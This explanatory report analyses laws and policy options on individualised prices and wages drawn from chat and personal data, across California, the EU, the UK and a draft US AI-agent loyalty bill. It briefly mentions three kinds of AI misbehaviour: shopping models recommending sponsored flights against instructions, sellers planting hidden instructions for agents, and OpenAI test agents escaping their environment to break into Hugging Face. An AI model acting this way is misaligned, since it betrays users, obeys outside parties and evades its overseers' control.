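Rules from California's privacy regulator count decisions about pay as "significant decisions", according to Akin Gump. Workers can opt out of having software make these decisions, with some exceptions. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that an employer need not offer an opt-out if workers can appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. Another exception covers pay software that works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, which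 might include software that accurately estimates the lowest wage someone would accept.

According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, the rules apply only to decisions made without human involvement. An employer whose managers properly consider each suggested wage before offering it would therefore not have to follow them.

California also passed several laws on AI at work in October 2026. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) reports that one bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire people, and another restricts surveillance tools meant to recognise workers' emotions. Neither directly limits how employers set wages. A proposal to make employers disclose their use of AI failed in committee earlier that year.

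### Why discrimination law does not protect desperation

Employers must already follow anti-discrimination laws when they use software to set pay. The National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Seek to Regulate Employer Use of AI for Wage Decisions* (2026) lists the main federal ones, which cover characteristics such as race, sex, religion, disability and age, but not being behind on rent. These laws forbid particular reasons for treating people differently and otherwise leave employers free to bargain, even with someone who badly needs the job.

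Discrimination laws can still help if need is correlated with a protected characteristic, such as sex. Suppose an employer pays $16 an hour to people who are behind on rent and $20 to everyone else in the same job. If 30 per cent of the women and 15 per cent of the men are behind, women earn $18.80 an hour on average and men earn $19.40.

Under the federal Equal Pay Act, a woman paid $16 could compare her pay with that of a man paid $20. The employer would have to show that the difference came from something other than sex. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2020 that the reason must be related to the job, so overdue rent would not qualify. Some other federal courts accept a wider range of reasons. A man paid $16 could not use the Act to compare his pay with that of another man paid $20, although his employer had taken advantage of him in the same way.

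Federal law protects some people in financial trouble. For instance, a private employer can't discriminate against an employee solely because they have been bankrupt. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also restricts reports about people's finances or personal lives that outside companies sell for use in employment decisions. An employer must get the person's written permission before it buys a report and give them a copy before using it against them.

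A broker that sold employers a label such as "behind on rent" might well have to follow that Act, but it could argue that setting pay isn't one of the uses the Act covers. Workers would also have to find out about the label, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that outside companies can feed scores and flags about workers into pay systems in ways that hide who supplied them. The Act's rules on bought reports would not apply if the employer had learned about the rent from its own chatbot.

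Disclosing pay ranges can protect people regardless of why an employer wants to pay them less. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive requires employers to tell applicants the starting pay or range for a job, which makes a very low individual offer harder to hide. According to Simpson and Dian-Hansell's *The Transposition Deadline Has Passed And Most Member States Missed It*, only Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta fully met the June 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law.

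### Europe's rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive forbids companies such as ride and delivery apps from using automated systems to process data about workers' private conversations or their emotional or psychological state. The companies also can't use these systems to collect personal data when someone is not working or offering to work. The limits apply from the start of recruitment and cover the self-employed.

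A delivery app would therefore break the rules if its pay software used a courier's chats about overdue rent with an AI assistant. The app might argue that talking to software isn't a private conversation. But if the courier wrote the messages while off duty, the ban on collecting data outside work should also apply.

The Directive does not stop an app from testing what pay a courier will accept, because the test needs only data from work. But the app would have to disclose the main factors in its pay decisions, how much each matters, and how workers' personal data or behaviour influence the result. Uber, for example, would have to explain what its chief executive meant by pricing trips "based on the driver".

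Platform workers can also ask for an explanation of an automated decision and have the company review it. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans, notes that a human must make or review decisions that greatly affect working conditions.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law, and many probably missed the deadline. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). In August, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) described progress across the EU as slow. Most of the Czech rules were due to start on 1 January 2027, a month late. It is not yet clear which countries have fully complied.

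Until a country passes a law implementing the Directive, workers there generally can't enforce it against a private company. The Directive doesn't apply to the UK drivers Binns and colleagues studied, because the UK has left the EU.

### Reusing a chat under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers customers and workers in every industry. Suppose a woman in Berlin tells an AI assistant that she has to travel to a funeral on Thursday, and the assistant's provider passes this on to a hotel, which charges her more.

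Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for a stated purpose and can't reuse it for an incompatible one. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends partly on what the person would expect and how the new use would affect them. Someone who asks an AI assistant for help with a trip doesn't expect the conversation to raise the price of her hotel, so the provider would almost certainly need her consent to use it that way.

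Consent has to be informed, specific and freely given, and the company must request it separately from its other terms, so agreeing to long terms of service would not count. Valid consent is even harder for employers to get, because European regulators think workers are rarely free to refuse their boss.

The hotel would also have to tell the woman where it got her data, usually within a month. That might be after her trip, but she could then complain to a regulator. Fines for serious violations can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

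The hotel would be in a stronger legal position if she mentioned the funeral to its own chatbot. The hotel could state in its privacy notice that it uses chats to set prices, so setting her price would not be a new purpose. Instead of asking for consent, it could claim a "legitimate interest" in charging profitable prices. A regulator would have to weigh that interest against hers. She would have a good argument that people in mourning don't expect this, but the outcome is less certain than when another company passes on the chat.

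The GDPR has stricter rules for a few kinds of sensitive data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these rules also cover information that reveals such facts indirectly. A question about storing insulin would probably count as health data, even if the person never mentioned having diabetes. The stricter rules don't cover debts, deadlines or job rejections, which are the facts most useful for setting prices and wages.

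Another rule restricts decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A wage offer probably has such an effect, but a $20 increase in the price of a heater probably doesn't. According to EU guidance, an individualized price could qualify if it were so high that it effectively stopped someone from buying. Companies can still make such decisions with the person's explicit consent or when a contract requires it, but the person can then ask for a human to step in.

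In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score could be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sold estimates of the lowest wages workers would accept might be making automated decisions about them, even if a manager at another company formally made each offer.

These laws seem to affect what companies do. When Meta announced that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads, it left out the EU, the UK and South Korea.

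### What California's privacy law leaves open

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is one of the strongest state privacy laws and covers workers as well as customers. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone. In 2022, the state's attorney general said people can ask to see these inferences even if the company produced them itself. A shopper could therefore ask a store for its estimate of what they would pay, although the store might try to withhold it as a trade secret.

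One of the law's main protections is the right to stop a company from selling personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. This right would help if an AI provider sold transcripts to shops. It doesn't apply when a shop uses what a customer told the shop's own chatbot, because the shop hasn't sold or shared anything.

The CCPA treats the contents of messages as sensitive unless the company using them is the intended recipient. A message to a shop's chatbot is intended for the shop, so it gets no extra protection unless it contains something sensitive for another reason, such as health information.

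Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent under the CCPA either. But the law mostly lets companies use data until someone objects, so they need consent much less often than in Europe. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigned for Colorado's ban, says Maryland's grocery law has a loophole based on consent. A shop might be able to use such a loophole by asking for permission when a customer joins its loyalty scheme.

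One California rule could stop a shop from using its own chats with customers to raise their prices. It allows companies to use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate, and generally only for purposes people would reasonably expect. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot for help with a broken boiler probably doesn't expect the shop to charge them more for a heater because of that chat. However, California's automated-decision rules don't treat ordinary retail prices as significant decisions, so they don't give the customer a right to opt out of an individualized price.

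The Massachusetts House approved a bill in 2026 that would bar companies from collecting more data than they need for their products and services, according to GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026). A shop's chatbot needs information about a customer's broken boiler to recommend a heater, so a limit on collection would not by itself stop the shop from using that information to set the heater's price.

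### Who counts as a data broker?

California's Delete Act lets residents use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their data. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days. They then have up to 45 more days to delete the person's data, and generally can't sell new data about that person afterwards.

Deletion works best for people who sign up early. A broker that labels someone as needing a sofa this month might sell the label several times before it has to process a request made today. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that shops have already bought.

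The Act defines a data broker as a business that sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. A grocery chain that sells data from its own loyalty scheme is not a broker for those data. The company behind Urban VPN could argue that it is not a broker for the conversations its extension copied, because the people who installed the extension were its own users. Its affiliate BiScience would find it harder to argue this if it sold conversations it got from Urban VPN. An AI provider that sold its users' chats would not be a broker, but users could still opt out of the sale under the CCPA.

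### Laws about chatbot conversations

A Utah law that took effect in May 2025 protects conversations with mental health chatbots. Companies that supply these chatbots generally can't sell or share what users type, or use it to choose which products to advertise to them. They can still advertise their own chatbot. The law doesn't cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT if nobody presents it as a source of therapy, even when users discuss mental health problems with it.

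New York's legislature passed a chatbot bill focused on children in 2026. It would stop minors from using companion chatbot features that use personal information to keep them engaged, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. No US law appears to generally ban companies from using adults' conversations with AI assistants for advertising or pricing.

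Work messages may have even less protection. When Spirit Airlines collapsed in 2026, it sold employee records, Microsoft Teams messages and millions of emails to Google for $10 million (Wilkins 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Google wanted the data for its AI research, and nobody has suggested that it used them to set pay. It also agreed with the flight attendants' union on steps to make the data anonymous.

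A bill in Washington state would stop employers from selling or transferring workers' data for AI training, even with names removed. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, said employers can now treat workers' emails and Slack messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". A ban on sales would not stop an employer from analysing those messages itself to work out who would stay without a raise.

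## Which kinds of rule would protect buyers and workers, and at what cost?

Information from a chat has to pass through several steps before a company can use it to raise a price or lower a wage. Five kinds of rule could protect buyers and workers, each at a different step.

| Rule | When it acts | Easiest way round it | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | After a firm sets an individual price or wage | Vague notices, or a notice on everything | People who turn down good offers |
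| Ban on individual prices or wages | When the firm sets them | Private discounts and steering | People who now get better terms than others |
| Limits on data use | Before the information reaches pricing or pay software | Other data that reveal the same thing | Users of services that advertising pays for |
| Duty of loyalty | When an agent chooses for its user | Sellers that influence the agent | Companies that earn money from ads or commission |
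| Stronger competition | When a person decides whether to refuse | Targeting people who have no alternative | Dominant firms |

### Telling people that a price is individual

The FTC argues that people choose where to shop, and whether to compare prices, partly on the assumption that everyone pays the same price. A notice should correct that belief, but it can help only people who see it, understand it and can buy elsewhere.

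In *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing*, Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues (2021) tested notices on 210 adults in Dublin and 210 in Santiago, Chile. Each person could buy equivalent items from two online shops, open in separate tabs. One shop raised or lowered some of its prices for that person. A third of participants saw repeated notices that the shop had used their personal data to calculate prices. Another third also read that they might be paying more or less than other people, and the rest saw no notice.

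Between 6 and 38 per cent of participants in Dublin and between 4 and 15 per cent in Santiago remembered the notices afterwards, depending on the wording and on how strictly the researchers defined remembering. The notices had no effect on what people bought. When the first shop had raised its price, participants paid an average of 2 per cent more than they would have paid in the other tab.

A notice can have a large effect if people understand it. In *Bargaining with Algorithms* (Porat 2024), participants could buy a $10 Walmart gift card in up to four rounds. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. One group had to read a notice that their decisions might change later prices, and almost all of them then answered a question about it correctly.

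When people in this group were offered a second-round price no higher than what they said the card was worth to them, 55 per cent refused it. Among people who were offered such a price in their last round and had no notice, 24 per cent refused. Some of the difference arises because people in their last round had nothing to gain by refusing, but the notice also made people refuse more often.

Holding out can be sensible. If someone who values the card at $8 buys it for $7, they gain $1 and the next price rises to $8. If they refuse, the next price falls to $6, and they can gain $2. But a traveller who needs a room tonight can't wait for another offer, and a seller might not lower its price at all.

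A company that chooses the wording of a notice can soften its effect. Van Boom, van der Rest and colleagues (2020) found in *Consumers Beware* that how a notice presents individual pricing affects whether people intend to buy. New York prevents this by fixing the wording, but the required mention of an algorithm may itself reassure buyers. In an experiment with insurance prices that depended on traits such as age and gender, people thought the differences were fairer, and were more likely to buy, if they believed an algorithm rather than a sales manager had set the prices (University of Colorado Boulder, *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination*, 2024).

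LPE Project's *Surveillance Pricing* objects that disclosure neither lowers prices nor stops companies from collecting data. Disclosure may still help enforcement. Nguyen (2025), in *How to Test New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law*, points out that the law gives researchers new ways to study these prices. For example, they could find pages with notices and compare what different people pay there. All the experiments here involved shoppers, so they do not show how a worker would respond to a notice about an individual wage.

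### Would a ban hurt poorer buyers?

The strongest objection to banning individual prices is that poorer people would lose discounts. Krishna's *In defense of surveillance pricing* calls for rules that stop airlines from exploiting someone travelling to a funeral but still let shops offer cheaper laptops to lower-income families. The Center for Data Innovation adds that a single price often shuts lower-income buyers out of a market.

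Suppose a laptop costs a shop $300 to supply, and 100 rich families would each pay up to $900 for it. Of 100 poorer families, 50 would pay up to $600 and 50 up to $500. The shop's most profitable single price is $900, which earns it $60,000 and leaves all the poorer families without a laptop. If the shop can tell which families are poorer, but not what each would pay, it offers them a price of $500 and earns another $20,000. The 50 families who would have paid $600 gain $100 each.

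If the shop can also read their chats, it can find out which families would pay $600 and charge them that. All the poorer families still get a laptop, but none is better off than if it hadn't bought one. Krishna's argument is therefore weakest where the data are most detailed. The shop could also offer the $500 price under a public rule, such as a discount for anyone who receives food assistance. The families would have to prove they qualify, which some would find embarrassing or difficult, but the shop wouldn't need to know anything else about them.

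Individual prices don't always favour poorer people, either. EPIC's *Maryland H.B. 895 Protection from Predatory Pricing Act* warns that they can make lower-income customers pay more, and cites a 2012 Wall Street Journal investigation of the office supplies chain Staples. The newspaper found that the chain's website tended to offer lower prices to people who lived near a rival's shop. The areas with lower prices also had higher average incomes, so having a rival nearby mattered more than being able to afford the higher price.

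The Capitol Forum's *How to Actually Ban Surveillance Pricing* notes that matinee tickets and end-of-season sales need no personal data, so these discounts would survive any ban. Others might not, but in a poll that Owens cites, 72 per cent of Americans preferred smaller average discounts to giving up their personal data for pricing. Owens's organisation campaigns for a ban and helped run the poll, but the participants in Dublin and Santiago also overwhelmingly rated individual prices as unfair, even when they got a discount.

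A ban on individual prices could make buyers pay more where firms compete for each customer separately. In the example of two shops on a street, the average price would rise from $5 to $10. In the example of five workers, a ban on individual wages would leave two without jobs, although those jobs had paid only the least they would accept.

### The UK's ban on charging loyal customers more

A UK rule on insurance gives some evidence about bans. Many home and car insurers used to raise prices each year for customers who renewed. Most used customers' characteristics to work out who was least likely to leave. Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one. They can still charge people different prices for different risks.

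Economists at the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator that made the rule, studied its effects using data from 16 home insurers and 13 car insurers. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, report these average prices for home insurance:

| Customers | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New | £176.64 | £222.36 |
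| Renewing | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Difference | £95.38 | £49.17 |

The gap between new and renewing customers' prices nearly halved, mostly because new customers paid more. The rule may not have caused that price increase, because insurers' expected cost of claims also rose by about £45 per policy. But without the rule, renewing customers would probably have paid more as costs rose. The regulator investigated some of the remaining gaps and generally found technical errors or an acceptable explanation.

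New car insurance customers paid £21 more than renewing customers before the rule and £109 more after it. The regulator counts this as a success because people who renew are much safer to insure and had been paying too much for their level of risk.

The rule applied to all insurers at once, so the economists had no unaffected group for comparison and compared policies on which insurers had charged loyal customers much more with policies on which they had not. They estimate that the rule lowered the average car insurance price by £6.63. Over ten years, that would save customers about £1.6 billion, though the figure could be from £163 million to £3 billion. The regulator had predicted £2.5 billion. The economists found no clear effect on average home insurance prices and mixed evidence on the quality of cover.

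People who switched insurer every year to get the best introductory deals were the most likely to lose. Insurers also had to pay to comply. Large firms that answered a voluntary question reported an average of £6.3 million in initial costs and £1.2 million in continuing costs.

The UK rule prevents one kind of price difference but still allows individual prices. It is unusually easy to check, because customers can ask for a quote as a new customer and compare it with their renewal price. Someone whose chat history had raised a price could not make a similar comparison unless they could also see the price for a person the seller knew nothing about.

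### Why banning one kind of data is not enough

Limits on data use could protect people before anyone sets a price, but a limit on one fact may do little if other facts reveal it. Suppose half of an airline's customers are rich, and the airline may not use their income. If 80 per cent of the rich customers and 20 per cent of the others have asked an assistant about business-class seats, a customer who has asked has an 80 per cent chance of being rich. If a separate clue is equally informative, a customer with both has a 94 per cent chance. A long chat history might contain dozens of such clues.

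Hiding users' finances nearly eliminated the wealth gap that Priyanshu and colleagues measured in shopping agents' recommendations. But the researchers had given rich and struggling users the same jobs, health and neighbourhoods, so the remaining facts could not reveal who was rich. In real life, those facts are correlated with wealth.

*When Agents Shop for You* raises a further difficulty for rules that restrict particular data fields. Such rules would miss a budget that an agent reveals through how it shops, because no field contains it. A rule about purpose would cover more, since it could forbid a company to use anything from a conversation to estimate what someone will pay or accept, whatever form the information takes. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, similarly urges the FTC to limit harmful uses of data and give people control over how companies use their data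 in pricing.

Giving people control works better when they can see how their data affect the price. Some of Porat's participants could stop the pricing software from using a decision. They tended to hide their purchases, which would have raised the next price, and leave their refusals visible. In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (Bó, Chen and Hakimov, 2023), people answered a survey that would affect the price of a product. Participants changed their answers to get a better price, but when the survey seemed unrelated to the product, they did so less successfully and asked for less privacy. Much of a chat history is like the unrelated survey, since few people would think to delete a question about microphones before buying headphones.

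Clear limits could also benefit AI companies. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people a helpful AI recommendation that carried a risk of higher prices later. For some, the higher prices would come from a leak of their personal data to a pricing algorithm. For others, a random draw would impose the same cost. When everyone knew the risk was 30 per cent, about half of each group used the AI. When they knew only that it was between 10 and 50 per cent, people at risk of a data leak used it less than those who faced the draw.

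Participants also offered to pay more than it was worth for a label that reliably showed whether an AI system protected their data. People might therefore use assistants more if they could trust a limit on pricing. But companies that rely on advertising would lose income if the limit also covered ads, and might charge for services that are now free. A limit on sharing data would not stop a shop from using what customers tell its own chatbot, unless the limit also covered that use.

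### Requiring agents to be loyal

Owens points out that the law requires a human agent, such as a lawyer or estate agent, to act in the client's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of US senator Mark Warner, would apply a similar duty to AI agents. It covers software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform for them, meaning one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month.

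Under the draft, an agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against their instructions or reasonable expectations. It could use personal data only as needed for the service, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. It would have to act with ordinary care and keep records of what it did. Users could not sign away these protections in the terms of service.

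Some breaches would be obvious. An agent would ignore an instruction if it booked a business-class ticket for a user who had asked for the cheapest flight. It would benefit at the user's expense if it chose a $400 flight over an identical $220 one because the airline paid commission. It would break the limits on data if it sold a hotel the reason for the user's trip.

A vaguer request would be harder to judge. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that is much more expensive than expected. If the agent earned nothing extra, the user would have to argue that the agent had been careless or had misunderstood what the user could reasonably expect. The agent's records would help only if they included the cheaper hotels it had considered.

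A legal duty also doesn't guarantee that an agent will be loyal. Some models recommended sponsored flights even when instructed to put the customer first. The draft would require companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that their agents comply. The FTC could remove a company from the register of approved providers, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

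Sellers could try to influence loyal agents by putting persuasive text or hidden instructions on their pages. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that advertising to an agent may be hard to distinguish from interfering with it. A shop might also argue that the duty doesn't apply to its own assistant because the assistant only recommends products and has no authority to act for the customer. Even a perfectly loyal agent could face an individual price that the seller had set using other data.

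Providers would probably have to rely more on subscriptions, which some users could not afford. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee.

### Hiding who is shopping

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari propose three changes to how agents work that could help hide a user's budget, but they did not test them.

An anonymizing intermediary would turn the user's description into a generic request before passing it to the agent that talks to the seller. "I'm a graduate student who needs headphones for the bus and the library" might become "wireless headphones with noise cancellation". The seller would learn less about the user's budget, but the agent could no longer judge which compromises a student would prefer. It might return with a good pair for $250 when a student would probably rather have a cheaper pair with fewer features.

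An agent that rotated profiles would present itself as a different kind of customer each time. This would prevent the seller from building a coherent picture of the user, but the user would lose consistent service. For example, an audiophile whose agent shopped as a student might see only basic headphones.

Pooling many buyers' requests would prevent sellers from linking a conversation to one person. Sellers would then be less able to tailor their help to a customer's past purchases. Pooling would also have to hide differences in what buyers say, because a seller can raise the price for someone who asks a technical question, such as one about driver impedance, without knowing who they are.

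*Oh the Prices You'll See* (2024) suggests letting customers trade their individual prices. If one person's price is $110 and another's is $80, the first could pay the second $90 to buy the product for them. The first would save $20 and the second would earn $10. This is a form of resale, so it wouldn't work for things that one buyer can't pass on to another.

### More competition

A rival's offer limits how much a seller can charge or how little an employer can pay, however much they know about the person. Owens wants regulators to block mergers that combine large sets of personal data and to undo some completed ones, such as Walmart's purchase of the television maker Vizio. Warner's bill would make large platforms give outside agents access on fair terms. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that truly independent agents could help people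 find the best deals and avoid manipulative website designs.

Before the 2022 rule, UK insurers competed hard for people who shopped around and charged more to those who did not. Price comparison websites sold 35 per cent of the home policies in the regulator's sample, yet renewing customers still paid much more than new ones. Agents that automatically compare prices at every renewal could help, but not where only one airline flies a route or only one employer is within reach.

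Opening platforms to outside agents also creates security risks. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Which rule suits which harm?

A rule like the UK's could work well for open price differences, where two people see different prices for the same product. It would forbid shops from charging recognised customers more than an anonymous visitor would pay at that moment. An agent or a regulator could check by asking for both prices. A shop might respond by raising the anonymous price, so the rule would not guarantee lower prices on average.

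That rule would not stop a shop from setting a high price for everyone and privately giving some people discounts. Preventing this calls for a ban on discounts unless their conditions are public and they start from a price many customers have recently paid. Students and people on low incomes could keep their discounts. But customers would lose the private offers a chatbot might make after they mention another shop, even genuine ones.

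Neither rule would affect steering, because steering leaves every price the same. A duty of loyalty, combined with tests that give an agent the same request from users with different incomes, fits this harm best. For a shop's own assistant, which people may not expect to be neutral, a more modest rule could require it to label sponsored products and show the cheapest product that meets the customer's request.

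Low wage offers are harder to detect than high prices, because workers rarely see what an employer would have offered someone else. A total ban on individualized pay could stop an employer from matching a rival's offer. A more precise rule would forbid employers to use information about a worker's debts, rent or private conversations, whatever its source. Employers could still infer from other data that a worker is desperate, so workers would also need a published pay range or a minimum wage for the job. In the example of five workers who each produce $30 an hour, a minimum of $20 protected all of them, but they would lose their jobs if the minimum were above $30.
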